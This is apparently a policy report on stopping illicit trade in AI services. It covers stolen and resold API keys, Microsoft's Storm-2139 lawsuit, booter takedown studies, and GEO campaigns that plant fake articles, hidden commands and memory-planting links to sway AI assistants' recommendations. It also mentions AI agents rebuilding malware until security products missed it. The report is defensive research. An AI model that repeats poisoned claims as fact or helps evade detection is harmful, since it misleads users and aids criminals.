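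Revoking stolen keys quickly makes each one worth less. In the eight-hour case, revoking the key after one hour would have cut the loss from nearly $1 million to about $125,000. Quick revocation also makes a reseller's service less reliable. The $60 reseller announced several outages, which Google's researchers think happened because victims discovered the thefts and revoked their keys.

Cancelling a stolen key may not be enough if the thief still controls the login that created it. Sugue describes an attacker who kept creating and deleting short-lived accounts inside the victim's cloud. The victim also has to shut out the intruder, which takes longer and may interrupt its work. A company that uses a separate key for each application can at least cancel one key without stopping its other applications.

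### Who is left with the bill

The owner of a stolen key normally gets the bill. *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* (Muncaster, 2026) quotes Google's researchers, who expect resellers to keep using up companies' quotas and passing the cost to victims before anyone detects the theft. This gives victims a strong reason to protect their keys, but they often realize it only after the first large bill.

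A provider that usually refunds charges run up on stolen keys has more reason to spend money on real-time spending caps than one that usually collects payment. Suppose a thief runs up a $1 million bill and the computing costs the provider $400,000. The provider loses $400,000 if it cancels the bill, but makes $600,000 if the victim pays in full, before counting the damage to its reputation. Few providers would deliberately allow theft for that profit, since a customer with a million-dollar bill may leave or sue.

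If providers refunded every charge made with a stolen key, customers could be careless with their keys. A sensible division would have the customer pay for these charges up to a cap it had chosen and the provider pay for anything above that. The customer would still have a reason to protect its keys, and the provider would have a reason to make sure the cap works. Small customers rarely change default settings, so the provider should also set a low default cap on new accounts.

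When resellers collect free credit, the provider itself bears the loss, so it has a reason to stop them. But it offers the credit to attract customers, and every extra check puts some of them off. It may reasonably accept some abuse as a cost of advertising.

Neither arrangement accounts for the harm to people whom buyers attack using the stolen access. Hultquist told Sugue's publication that protecting these accounts would also spare others "a deluge of cheap, autonomous attacks". A provider and a customer who considered only their own losses would therefore spend too little on prevention, even if they divided those losses perfectly.

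### Switching to open models

These measures may achieve little if buyers can switch to an open model. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) gave some support to this objection in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, published in November 2026. The NCSC had seen a marked rise since September in attacks that used AI. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency attributed the attackers' lower costs largely to hacking software "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers".

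The word "or" suggests that many attackers could use either, though the NCSC gave no figures for how many used each source. It also said that none of the weaknesses the attackers exploited were new. Someone trying known flaws on thousands of badly maintained computers probably loses little by switching to an open model. The same goes for someone writing scam emails, or an agency producing a thousand promotional articles a month.

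Thieves go to so much trouble to steal access to commercial models because buyers prefer them to open ones, at least at today's very low prices. A buyer who chooses a leading model at $60 a month might choose an open one if the leading model cost $200, so current sales don't show how many buyers would stay if a crackdown raised prices.

Some attackers would have good reasons to keep paying for a frontier model, one of the most capable available. An attacker who needs a long series of steps to go right gains a lot from a small improvement in reliability. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time completes 20 steps in a row 36% of the time. At 99% per step, that rises to 82%. Attackers looking for unknown flaws in well-defended systems probably benefit most. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reports that in December two AI models solved the hardest hacking test that Britain's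 AI Security Institute has built, which contained no planted flaw.

Other buyers need a particular company's model. A firm that wants to train its own model on Claude's answers can't get them from another model, and a researcher comparing GPT with Gemini has to use both. Many programmers in China also prefer Claude for difficult code, though some would presumably accept a slightly worse model if it were much cheaper and worked every day.

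A crackdown would therefore leave the trade with fewer casual buyers and a larger share of spies, skilled attackers and companies copying models. That is still useful for some purposes. If open models are a year behind the leading models for a given kind of attack, keeping attackers off the leading ones gives defenders up to a year to fix the flaws they can find, and less time as open models catch up.

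Driving attackers to open models also has a drawback, because no provider can see their requests or close their accounts. A provider has some chance of noticing an attack made through resold access, although stolen and pooled accounts make that harder. Without that chance, defenders would have to rely more on what they see at the target. The NCSC says current hacking software is noisy and easy to detect there, but warns that later versions may be quieter.

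Attackers can also steal the computing power that open models need. Google's researchers found thieves using hijacked cloud accounts to rent graphics processors, the chips that run AI models. Better protection for cloud logins and limits on how much hardware an account can rent would hinder these attackers whether they used open or closed models. Stricter sign-up checks at Anthropic or OpenAI would not hinder those using open models. None of these measures would affect an attacker who pays for the hardware.

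## Acting in law against sellers and their customers

A provider can close a reseller's accounts, but it needs a court's help to identify the people behind them or seize a website that another company hosts. In December 2024, Microsoft filed what it calls its first legal case against people creating harmful AI content. Many of the defendants used aliases and lived abroad. Businesses that pay for GEO campaigns are much easier to find, and consumer law already covers much of what they buy.

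### The case against Storm-2139

In July 2024, Phillip Misner, who leads Microsoft's AI incident team, learned that someone had stolen a customer's key to an AI image generator and was using it to make sexualised images of celebrities. Microsoft cancelled the key, but more stolen keys soon appeared on an anonymous message board. These keys worked on Azure OpenAI, the service through which Microsoft sells businesses access to OpenAI's models.

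Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* divides the group, Storm-2139, into creators, providers and users. The creators wrote a program with a simple screen for requesting images, and relay software that attached a stolen key to each request. The providers adapted these tools and supplied them to users, often at several price levels. Users needed a provider with working keys, but they didn't need technical skill.

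In a federal court in Virginia, Microsoft sued ten people it couldn't yet name. Law360's *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network* (2024) dates the lawsuit to 19 December 2024. Akin's *Microsoft Files Amended Complaint in Case Against Malicious Use* (2025) notes that Microsoft filed under seal, so the case stayed secret until January. By then the court had authorised Microsoft to seize a website central to the operation.

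Microsoft's proposed *Amended Complaint* (2025) sets out the legal grounds:

- Computer crime law, because the defendants entered Microsoft's systems with stolen keys.
- Copyright law, because they bypassed the technical locks on its software.
- Trademark law, because the images carried hidden data naming Microsoft as their source.
- Racketeering law, which let Microsoft treat the people who made the tools and those who used them to make abusive images as one enterprise.
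- Virginia law on interfering with property and with other people's contracts.

The racketeering claim is the most useful one against a supply chain, since a toolmaker can't escape it just by leaving the abuse to customers. In its copyright claims, Microsoft asked for $200 to $2,500 for each of at least 2,500 acts, or between $500,000 and $6.25 million in total, as an alternative to recovering its actual losses. It would probably struggle to collect that from someone in Iran or Vietnam.

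When the filings became public, people in the group's chat channels tried to guess who the unnamed defendants were. Some posted personal details and photographs of Microsoft's lawyers, and others wrote to the lawyers to blame somebody else. CyberScoop's *Microsoft IDs developers behind alleged generative AI hacking-for-hire scheme* quotes a message about another seller, who allegedly charged over $100 for access: "The old guys you are trying to sue don't even sell anything." The writer may have been protecting a friend or hurting a competitor. Microsoft later named that seller as a defendant but didn't say whether the message had helped.

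In February 2025 Microsoft named four defendants, who appeared to live in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. One controlled the image program, and the other three ran versions of the relay software. The Hong Kong defendant's version worked with Google's cloud, apparently using stolen Google keys, so the network already had a second supplier. Microsoft also added to the case three users who had got into its systems but didn't seem to have made forbidden images. It dropped its claims against a developer in Illinois to avoid complicating any criminal case, and prepared to refer members of the group to law enforcement.

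### What the lawsuit changed

The seizure clearly frightened people and took away a website they were using, but it is much less certain that it reduced the abuse. Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008* says the case cut off the group's revenue, but gives no count of images, customers or stolen keys before and after. Its entry on Storm-2139 also mentions no arrests, damages or final judgment, whereas its entry on another case reports that an Egyptian court sent members of a phishing group to prison for two to three years.

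Microsoft's court filing suggests that much of the benefit came from cancelling the stolen keys, about three months before the company sued. Microsoft alleges that the group used the keys from July to September 2024 and would have continued if the company had not cancelled and replaced them. The lawsuit could still help to identify the group's members and stop them from starting again with newly stolen keys, which Microsoft thought they were likely to do.

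Cancelling access isn't always enough. In a later case, the defendants sold code-signing certificates, which make a program look trustworthy to Windows, and used shell companies and forged identity documents to get past the checks. Microsoft revoked more than 200 certificates in October 2025, but the sales continued. According to internetcases' *Computer Crime* (2026), a New York court treated this as a reason to let Microsoft seize the sellers' web address.

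Microsoft has measured the effect of at least one lawsuit, its 2023 case against Storm-1152, a group in Vietnam that had created about 750 million fake Microsoft accounts. Microsoft reports that court seizures and better detection together reduced fraudulent sign-ups by about 60%, but it doesn't separate the two causes or state how long the reduction lasted. Even so, a similar before-and-after count of requests made with stolen keys would have made the Storm-2139 case far more informative.

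### Arrests, seizures and police adverts

The best measurements come from booters, the attack-for-hire services that PayPal also tried to cut off. *Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) used records from decoy machines that booters had unknowingly enlisted in their attacks. It modelled how many attacks to expect each week between June 2016 and April 2019, allowing for the upward trend and seasonal changes such as school holidays. It found five periods when attacks fell well below the expected number, all close to a police action, a court case or the closure of a market.

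| Event | Average fall in attacks | Duration | Equivalent in normal weeks of attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| HackForums closes its booter section, October 2016 | 30% | 13 weeks | 3.9 |
| Sentencing over the booter vDOS, December 2017 | 24% | 3 weeks | 0.7 |
| Police close Webstresser, April 2018 | 21% | 3 weeks | 0.6 |
| Sentencing over the Mirai botnet and other actions, October 2018 | 40% | 8 weeks | 3.2 |
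| FBI seizes 15 web addresses and announces three arrests, December 2018 | 32% | 10 weeks | 3.2 |

The last column is the fall multiplied by its duration. A 30% fall for 13 weeks is about equivalent to stopping all attacks for 3.9 weeks.

By that measure, the most effective event was the closure of the booter section on HackForums, a large underground forum where booters advertised and customers compared them. No seizure was needed, as the forum's owner closed the section after a phone call with an FBI agent, though a series of damaging events had preceded the call. A replacement forum appeared a few months later but attracted only about 800 members.

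Closing Webstresser, then the biggest booter, had a much shorter effect. Attacks on the Netherlands more than doubled for four weeks, presumably in revenge for the Dutch police leading the operation. The FBI's action in December 2018 took seven services offline at once, including two of the three largest, which made it harder for customers to find a working one. Growth resumed the following March, when one of the closed services returned under a similar name. The remaining large booter ended up with about 60% of the market, so a later action against it might have done unusual damage.

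Court sentences had no consistent effect. The 40% fall in October 2018 followed the sentencing of one of the people behind Mirai, a botnet used in some very large attacks, but other disruptions happened around the same time. Several other well-publicised court cases didn't coincide with a significant fall. Collier and colleagues also cite research by Ladegaard, who found that publicity about severe sentences seemed to increase revenue in online drug markets.

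Collier and colleagues found the falls in attacks first and then matched them to events. With so many arrests and court cases in three years, some matches could be coincidences. But differences between countries make a causal link more plausible. For example, the December 2018 action had no significant effect on attacks in France, which may have had its own French-language booters.

Britain's National Crime Agency tried a cheaper approach. From late December 2017 to June 2018, it bought Google adverts warning young people in Britain who searched for booters that attacks were illegal. With attacks in each country indexed to 100 in June 2016, the slope of the British trend fell from 3.2 during 2017 to about zero during the campaign, while the American slope rose from 5.3 to 6.8. British attacks started growing again a few months after the adverts stopped.

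One advertising campaign in one country isn't conclusive, and a British court sentenced a teenager over vDOS in the month the campaign began. But the sentencing coincided with only three weeks of fewer attacks in Britain, whereas growth in attacks there stopped for seven or eight months. Collier and colleagues think the adverts worked because newcomers had believed that using a booter was harmless and more or less legal.

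The Storm-2139 seizure looks most like the closure of a single booter, so a reasonable guess is a few weeks of disruption. Acting against many access resellers at once, or persuading forums and shopping sites to stop listing them, might do more. Warnings would probably have little effect on spies or professional thieves, but they seem better suited to people making images for fun or small-business owners who have just heard of GEO.

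### Rules on hidden advertising and fake reviews

A company that sells blood-pressure monitors can't abandon its name as easily as a reseller can drop an alias. Regulators can collect fines from it, and its customers may leave if they learn what it did. The United States, the European Union and China all have rules that cover at least part of what such a company might buy from a GEO agency.

| Place | Hidden advertising | Fake reviews | Penalties |
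|---|---|---|---|
| United States | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act bans deceptive practices, which can include failing to disclose a paid endorsement | An FTC rule in force since October 2024 bans creating or selling them, and buying them if the business knew or should have known | More than $50,000 for each knowing violation of the review rule |
| European Union | The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans paid promotion disguised as editorial content | The same directive bans submitting them or commissioning someone else to do so | For some cross-border infringements, a maximum fine of at least 4% of turnover in the countries concerned |
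| China | The Advertising Law requires people to be able to recognise an advert, and bans adverts disguised as news | The Anti-Unfair Competition Law bans false publicity and helping another business with it through fabricated reviews | Up to 2 million yuan in serious false-publicity cases |

The word "commissioning" in the European rule covers the client as well as the agency. In America the client might argue that it didn't know what the agency was writing. That would be a weak defence for the logistics firm whose agency invented a tenth anniversary, if the firm had seen the articles, because it would have known the anniversary was false. The FTC's guidance on endorsements also warns that advertising agencies and review brokers can be liable for their own role.

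These rules leave some gaps. European law requires a search service to disclose payments for a higher ranking, but a GEO agency pays a news site or posts for free, so the assistant's provider has no payment to disclose. Labels may not help the assistant's user either, because an agency could mark an article as an advert, as the law requires, and the assistant could repeat its claims without the label. Providers would have to include the label in the answer or give labelled pages less weight.

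The law is less clear on memory-planting buttons. No rule in the table mentions them. Their misleading labels could well count as a deceptive practice, but a regulator would have little precedent for arguing this.

### Proving a case against a buyer

In Beijing Youth Daily, Fu Zhong, a former prosecutor, proposes judging whether GEO work is illegal by whether it contains untrue information. False praise can break the law, as can false criticism of a competitor. Fu says Chinese authorities have pursued few such cases because investigators need to understand law, publicity and online platforms, and because many people in the trade don't think they are doing anything illegal.

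Everyone involved can also blame someone else. The brand can point to the agency, the agency can call its work content optimisation, and the assistant's provider can say it only collected what was on the web. Lian Yunbo, of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, adds that a single article may look like ordinary promotion, and that its purpose becomes clear only when it is read with the rest of the campaign. An assistant may also give a distorted answer one day and a normal one the next.

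A regulator can avoid part of this problem by focusing on the articles. A fake review is illegal whether or not an assistant repeats it, so the regulator doesn't have to reproduce the assistant's answer. The selling agencies' routine business records are also useful evidence. Invoices identify the client, and the keyword lists and screenshots that agencies supply as proof of delivery show the campaign's purpose.

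American regulators have used this approach against fake reviews written for people. In 2022 the FTC and six states sued Roomster, a room rental website, for buying fake reviews, and sued the man who sold them. The seller settled for $100,000. Roomster and its owners later agreed to pay $1.6 million, a small part of a judgment they couldn't afford to pay in full.

The FTC has been less consistent about toolmakers. In 2024 it accused Rytr, which sold an AI writing assistant, of giving customers the means to produce fake reviews. Rytr settled, but in December 2025 the FTC cancelled the settlement order, partly because it thought the order burdened AI innovation. An American case against a GEO client would therefore probably be easier than one against a company that only supplies writing software. It is unclear whether American or European regulators have yet used these rules against a GEO vendor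 or its client.

Even a large fine has little effect if clients rarely pay it. Suppose a campaign earns a client 10,000 yuan after the agency's fee, and the fine is 200,000 yuan. The campaign stops being worthwhile once the client has more than a one-in-20 chance of paying the fine. If regulators fine one client in 1,000, the expected fine is only 200 yuan.

Agencies' client lists could make enforcement much more efficient. If China has 1,000 agencies of equal size, investigating 50 of them and fining every client who bought false claims would catch one in 20 of those clients. That would still be a lot of work, and honest clients would need a chance to show that they had bought only accurate articles. Competitors could take on some of the enforcement, since a company that loses sales to invented reviews has its own reason to sue.

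### The wristband that didn't exist

China's best-known case began on 15 March 2026, when the annual consumer-rights television broadcast showed a GEO program promoting a smart wristband made up for the test. Gu Nian reports that within minutes the program wrote more than ten articles with exaggerated specifications and fake reviews, some calling the product the best in its industry. After the articles went online, some AI assistants included the wristband in their recommendations.

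The test showed that some assistants could recommend a product with no customers and no history. Like other tests with invented products, it was weaker evidence of what a typical client gets. But Beijing Youth Daily describes an obscure liquor brand that used small websites to claim a higher score than Moutai and Wuliangye, two of China's most famous spirits. Several assistants then put the brand in their top ten, despite plenty of competing information.

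By June, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, had started a campaign against abuses of AI applications, with "AI data poisoning" as a main target. Zhang Dezhi, of the China Advertising Association, thinks existing laws, including the Advertising Law and the Anti-Unfair Competition Law, already give authorities enough to act on. People in the news industry called for an official list of approved sources that assistants would use first. A client can't judge from any of this how likely it is to be fined.

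Beijing Youth Daily found that most big Chinese assistants had strengthened their source notices, warnings or handling of suspicious content. According to Zhang, DeepSeek ranks government sites, brands' registered websites and central news media first. It ranks licensed local and trade media next, using them to confirm claims, and treats accounts without a news licence as high-risk. Zhang doesn't say whether DeepSeek introduced this ranking because of the broadcast.

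Such a ranking should make cheap posts on self-publishing accounts less effective. It may also increase demand for paid articles on licensed news sites. That would help somewhat by making campaigns more expensive, but much of the extra money would go to those sites. An honest small business that can't afford a paid article could become harder to find.

Before the broadcast, some vendors offered to influence a model's answers or make it recommend a product. By June they more often advertised "source management", monitoring across several models, or making a brand's description more accurate. Some may have changed their services too, but Beijing Youth Daily concluded that the trade had never gone away and that the exposure had made more people aware of it. Wang Dingtao, the industry figure who described the most eager buyers, said customers had become clearer about wanting assistants to mention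 them, preferably in flattering terms.

### When exposure brings customers

A television exposé can discourage existing customers and still increase sales. Suppose 2,000 companies buy GEO services and the exposé scares off a quarter of them. If a million other business owners see it and one in 1,000 decides to try the service, the trade loses 500 customers but gains 1,000.

Nobody has published actual sales figures. The Chinese market was already growing quickly, so an agency being busy in June doesn't prove that the broadcast helped it. The broadcast also warned people who use AI assistants and put pressure on the assistants' providers, and these benefits could have outweighed a modest increase in agencies' sales.

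Publicity is more likely to backfire when most potential buyers have never heard of the service and the report demonstrates that it works. A business owner could learn from the wristband test that the service existed and was quick and effective, without seeing any client fined. British police avoided much of this problem with booters by showing their adverts only to people already searching for the service.

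A consumer regulator could copy that method and buy adverts beside searches for guaranteed places in AI answers. The advert could explain that the client, as well as the agency, may have to pay a penalty for invented reviews. Naming a company that had already paid one would make the advert more convincing. Journalists could leave out vendors' names and prices, and describe a failed campaign as well as a successful one. The removals company that never appeared in an answer would be a good example of a failure.

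## Comparing the interventions by cost and testing whether they worked

A search advert costs far less than a lawsuit, and a lawsuit may cost less than changing how an assistant chooses its sources. To compare them, a defender needs to know how much profit each one takes from sellers, and for how long. Thomas and colleagues argue that nobody can evaluate an intervention without a clear account of what criminals spend, and they judge interventions by their effect on profit. A simple formula along those lines is:

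**benefit per defender dollar = monthly profit removed per seller × sellers affected × months until replacement ÷ defender's cost**

"Months until replacement" means the time sellers need to find a substitute for what they lost. The defender should also put a dollar figure on the harm to honest users, such as customers locked out of their accounts, and subtract it before dividing by the cost.

### An invented seller

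In this invented example, a seller has 40 clients who each pay $100 a month. Each month, the payment service takes 10%, tools cost $200, accounts cost $22.50 per client, and expected losses from disruption are $200. That leaves a monthly profit of $2,300.

Suppose a defender tries one of four measures. Removing a tool forces the seller to use a substitute that costs $600 a month. Tighter sign-up checks double the price of accounts. Action by payment companies drives away half the clients and raises the fee on the remaining payments to 25%. Changes to the assistant make manipulation half as effective, so clients will pay only $50.

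| Monthly amount | Before | Tool removed | Account prices doubled | Payment action | Effectiveness halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $4,000 | $4,000 | $4,000 | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Payment fees | $400 | $400 | $400 | $500 | $200 |
| Tools | $200 | $600 | $200 | $200 | $200 |
| Accounts | $900 | $900 | $1,800 | $450 | $900 |
| Expected disruption | $200 | $200 | $200 | $200 | $200 |
| Profit | $2,300 | $1,900 | $1,400 | $650 | $500 |
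| Profit removed | – | $400 | $900 | $1,650 | $1,800 |

If each measure affects 100 such sellers, the returns depend on what the defender spends and how long the effect lasts:

| Measure | Defender's cost | Return per dollar after one month | Months until replacement | Total return per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool removed | $5,000 | 8 | 1 | 8 |
| Account prices doubled | $50,000 | 1.8 | 6 | 10.8 |
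| Payment action | $50,000 | 3.3 | 3 | 9.9 |
| Effectiveness halved | $200,000 | 0.9 | 12 | 10.8 |

After one month, removing the tool looks by far the best, and making manipulation less effective has cost more than it took from sellers. Over the full period, the four measures have similar returns, and the inputs are too rough for the difference between 9.9 and 10.8 to be meaningful. But if sellers needed three months to replace the tool, removing it would return 24 per dollar, more than twice as much as any other measure.

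The ranking therefore depends heavily on replacement time, which a defender can seldom know in advance. Exploit kits were replaced quickly, with Neutrino mostly filling Angler's place within ten days. AI may shorten replacement time further. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian espionage group whose AI agents checked whether security products had detected its malware, then modified and rebuilt it until those products no longer detected it. Few GEO agencies have a spy service's skills, but the software they would need to rebuild is much simpler.

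Harm to honest users can change the ranking too. Suppose the tool is a website plugin, and 1,000 honest website owners each spend $50 replacing it. They lose $50,000 in total, while the sellers lose only $40,000 before they find a substitute, so the measure does more harm than good. If the tighter sign-up checks cost 4,000 honest customers $30 each in lost time, the return on those checks falls from 10.8 to 8.4.

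Two measures can also make the business unprofitable together when neither would alone. Payment action leaves the seller with a profit of $650, and halving effectiveness leaves $500. If the defender does both, the seller has 20 clients paying $50 each and costs of $1,100, so the business loses $100 a month and the seller would do better to quit.

### Lost profit and actual harm

Lost profit is only a proxy for adversarial pressure, the weighted count of manipulation attempts. A seller who pays $400 more for tools still has 40 clients and presumably runs as many campaigns as before. The same is true when account prices double, unless the seller charges clients more and some of them leave.

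The other two measures do reduce pressure in the example. Payment action removes 20 clients from each of 100 sellers for three months, which prevents 6,000 client-months of manipulation at $8.33 each. Halving effectiveness leaves the campaigns running but halves their success for a year, which is equivalent to preventing 24,000 client-months, also at $8.33 each. The money spent on tools and accounts prevents no client-months.

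Real sellers differ in size, so higher costs would drive some out of business. A seller with only 10 clients makes $275 a month on the same terms and would lose $125 a month after the tool's removal. But if its clients moved to a bigger seller, its departure would make little difference to anyone's assistant.

The formula can also undervalue a good intervention. If GEO clients don't notice that their campaigns have become half as effective, agencies can still charge $100, and the formula shows no benefit even though users are better protected.

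Even a large fall in attempts may do less good than it appears to. *Concentrating Correctly on Cybercrime Concentration* (Clayton, Moore and Christin, 2015) reports that when the hosting company McColo was disconnected, some security companies saw total spam fall by 50% to 75%, but most of the spam that disappeared was the kind that filters already blocked easily. People's inboxes may not have changed much. Similarly, a defender who stopped a thousand crude promotional articles but missed one convincing lie about a heart drug would have greatly reduced the number of attempts without stopping the most harmful one.

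### Spending more than the criminals earn

Defenders can easily spend more on a problem than the people behind it make. *Measuring the Cost of Cybercrime* (Anderson, Barton and colleagues, 2012) estimates what online crime costs society. It separates criminals' revenue, victims' direct losses, indirect losses such as people avoiding online banking, and the cost of defence. Defence costs include security software, police work and the inconvenience of missing an important message that a filter wrongly marked as spam.

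A botnet that sent a third of the world's spam in 2010 earned its owners about $2.7 million, while worldwide spending on spam prevention probably exceeded $1 billion. If the senders of the other two-thirds earned money at the same rate, defenders would have spent more than $120 for every dollar the spammers made.

Anderson and colleagues estimated that, for new kinds of computer crime as a whole, indirect losses and defence costs were at least ten times what the criminals earned. But defences against tax and welfare fraud cost much less than the amounts stolen. *Measuring the Changing Cost of Cybercrime*, a 2019 update by Anderson and several of the same colleagues, found broadly similar results.

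The exact ratios are very uncertain. Anderson and colleagues refused to add up their own table because they feared people would quote the total without its caveats. Clayton (2020), who worked on both studies, summarised the 2012 results as about 10 cents per person for cybercrime and about $100 for defence, a ratio of a thousand to one. MIT Technology Review's *No One Knows How Much Cybercrime Really Costs* (2016) cites an estimate that spam costs $20 billion a year, including items such as storage.

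Anderson and colleagues concluded that society should spend less on preparing for computer crime and much more on catching the criminals. They estimated that the world spent roughly $400 million a year on law enforcement against computer crime and $3.4 billion on antivirus software.

Spammers may have earned little because filters blocked most of their messages, so a high ratio of defence costs to criminal income doesn't prove that the defences were wasteful. It is more useful to ask what the next dollar would achieve. Anderson and colleagues suggest that a government should keep spending as long as each extra dollar prevents at least a dollar of losses. The later history of exploit kits also counts against always shifting money to the police, since safer browsers seem to have done more lasting damage to that trade than arrests did.

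The cost of a defence is easy to overlook when it takes each user only a few seconds at a time. Suppose an assistant with 100 million users asks each of them to approve a new memory twice a month, and each request takes three seconds. In total, users would spend about 167,000 hours a month on these requests. If an hour of a user's time is worth $15, that costs users $2.5 million a month, about 11 times the combined profit of the 100 invented sellers. Planted memories might be costing users more than that, but the provider should find out whether they are before adding the request. Refusing to save memories from prefilled links would take almost none of users' time.

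Some measures cost so little that even a small effect would justify them. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) reports that the adverts British police showed to people searching for attack-for-hire services cost only a few thousand pounds. Similar adverts in other European countries had mixed short-term results. A German call centre that warned people about infected computers cost about €2 million to set up and run for its first year. It notified 315,518 people, at roughly €6 each, and fewer than 1% needed help by telephone. An AI provider could similarly warn customers whose keys appear in stolen data, though it would need to check how many then replaced the keys.

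### Rating the interventions

In the table below, "high" means a measure would probably stop most of the activity it targets, and "low" means sellers could probably get around it within days. "Measured" entries are based on a test with AI models or on a study of the older trade named in brackets. "Inferred" entries are based on how the product works or on a looser comparison. "Unknown" means there is too little evidence for a rating.

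| Intervention | Influence over answers | Unrestricted chatbots | Unauthorised access | Cost to honest users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train models to resist manipulation | High for hidden commands (measured), low for articles (inferred) | Medium for jailbroken models, none for open ones (inferred) | None (inferred) | Some harmless requests refused |
| Save no memories from prefilled links | High for buttons, none for articles (inferred) | None (inferred) | None (inferred) | Lost shortcuts |
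| Give less weight to pages that anyone can post | Medium (inferred from search spam) | None (inferred) | None (inferred) | Small firms become harder to find |
| Remove shared tools | Low (inferred) | Medium (measured for exploit kits) | Low (inferred) | Lawful users lose updates |
| Close payment accounts | Low (inferred) | Medium for PayPal (measured for booters), unknown for cryptocurrency | Medium for cards and PayPal (measured for spam and booters), unknown for Chinese apps | Money frozen by mistake |
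| Check and limit new accounts | Unknown | Medium for services on commercial models (inferred) | Medium (measured for Twitter and Google) | Delays and failed checks |
| Cap spending and revoke stolen keys | None (inferred) | Medium for services on stolen keys (inferred) | High for stolen keys, none for free credit (inferred) | Interrupted services |
| Seize websites and arrest sellers | Unknown | Low to medium, for some weeks (measured for booters) | Low to medium (inferred from booters) | Probably small |
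| Fine client companies | Unknown | Not applicable | Unknown | Legal costs for honest clients |
| Show warnings beside searches | Unknown | Medium for casual users (measured for booters) | Unknown | Probably very small |

The ratings apply only to the sellers that an intervention can reach. Even the entries based on measurements mostly come from other trades, whose customers may behave differently.

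The measures marked "unknown" may still be worth funding. Fining client companies might be the most effective measure against GEO, but regulators have hardly tried it. When a measure is cheap and a poor result would do little damage, a small trial may be worth more than spending a lot more on a familiar measure.

### One takedown, four measurements

Booters are also a good example of how to test an intervention. In December 2022, police in several countries seized 49 web addresses belonging to 48 booters, and they seized 13 more the following May. Vu and colleagues worked with the police and ran the page that visitors to the seized addresses saw. They compared the number of attacks recorded by four sources over two years with the number expected from earlier trends and the time of year.

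| Source | Weekly attacks before and after the December seizure | What it can miss or distort |
|---|---|---|
| Decoy servers run from Cambridge | About 45,000 to 25,000 | Attacks that don't use machines of the type the decoys imitate |
| A second network of decoys | About 80,000 to 40,000 | The same attacks |
| Alerts from customers of the security company Netscout | About 100,000 to 70,000, for the type of attack most associated with booters | Short, weak attacks that trigger no serious alert |
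| Totals that booters publish to attract customers | About 55 million to 45 million | Invented totals, and the quarter of booters that publish none |

These falls range from 18% to 50%, so a researcher with only one source could have reached a quite different estimate of the effect's size. In all four sources, the effect lasted about six weeks at most. The May seizure had no clear effect in any of them.

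Part of the December fall may have been seasonal and not caused by the police seizures. The Cambridge decoys had also recorded a drop around Christmas 2021, when there was no comparable seizure. The statistical model's coefficients imply a fall of about 37% that Christmas and 39% after the seizures a year later. Two of the four sources showed no significant fall at Christmas 2021, so the season probably doesn't explain the whole December fall. Vu and colleagues treat the measured effect as an upper limit on what the seizures achieved.

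Visits to the booters' websites made the operation look like a much more lasting success than it was. Of the 48 booters seized in December, 25 came back under new addresses, half of them within 19 hours, but the new sites attracted 80% to 90% fewer visits than the old ones. Attacks still returned to their earlier level, apparently because new, smaller booters opened. The two largest booters, which accounted for more than half of self-reported attacks, had survived both seizures.

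### Baseline and staggered rollout

Anyone testing a measure against the manipulation of AI assistants should start recording prices, sales and attempted manipulation well before introducing the measure, ideally a full year before. Otherwise an ordinary lull after the Christmas shopping season could look like success. The record should also include the date of every model update, since an update can suddenly change what an assistant recommends.

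A baseline can mislead if it covers only the sellers who are easy to find. Thomas and colleagues warn that careful criminals avoid forums, and that gangs that do everything themselves have no reason to advertise there. A fall in forum listings might mean only that sellers have moved to private chats.

The defender can then apply the measure to some sellers before others. A defender who knows of 100 sellers could pick 50 at random, report their payment accounts in the first month, and report the other 50 three months later. Choosing at random prevents the defender from starting with the most careless sellers, who might have failed anyway. If 30% of the first group and 10% of the second had closed after three months, chance alone would be unlikely to explain the difference. With so few sellers, a difference of 20% to 10% would be inconclusive.

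A staggered rollout can exaggerate the effect if the activity moves from one group to the other. Suppose resellers open 1,000 accounts a week in each of two regions, and a provider introduces identity checks in only one of them. Weekly sign-ups fall to 200 in that region and rise to 1,600 in the other. Simply comparing the two regions would put the reduction at 87.5%, but the total has fallen by only 10%, from 2,000 to 1,800.

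Something similar happened with web addresses. China's registry used to charge about $1 for an address ending in .cn. It then raised the price tenfold, limited the number each person could buy and began checking identities. Clayton and colleagues report that spammers almost completely stopped registering .cn addresses but moved to Russia's .ru. The change apparently raised their costs a little. A researcher who studied only .cn would have missed the move and greatly overestimated the effect on spam.

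Some measures shouldn't be staggered. A provider that knows of 1,000 stolen keys shouldn't leave half of them working to create a comparison group, because their owners could be charged for the thieves' use. It could instead randomise something less urgent, such as which customers first receive a new default spending cap.

### Prices, sales and attempts

The doubling of stolen-account prices in 2026 showed that a defender needs sales figures as well as prices. Even when the defender knows both, revenue can mislead. Suppose a shop pays $1 to obtain each stolen account and sells 1,000 a month at $6 each. New controls raise its cost to $4 per account, so it charges $9 and sells 700. Its revenue rises from $6,000 to $6,300, which makes the controls look like a failure, but its profit falls from $5,000 to $3,500 and 300 fewer accounts change hands. If the defender can't observe the shop's costs,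 the number of working accounts sold is a better guide than revenue.

Providers can also count the attempts that reach their models, including hidden commands, promotional entries in memory and requests through known resellers. This count measures adversarial pressure more directly than any price does, but it also depends on the provider's detector, and a better detector can raise the count even when the true number of attempts is falling.

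One remedy is for the provider to plant harmless test cases and see how many the detector catches. If the detector catches 40 of 100 test cases in March and finds 400 real attempts, that suggests there were about 1,000 in all. If an improved version catches 80 of 100 in June and finds 600 attempts, that suggests about 750. The estimated total has fallen by a quarter even though the number found has risen by half. The estimate depends on how well the test cases represent real attempts, and both will omit kinds of manipulation that nobody has thought of.

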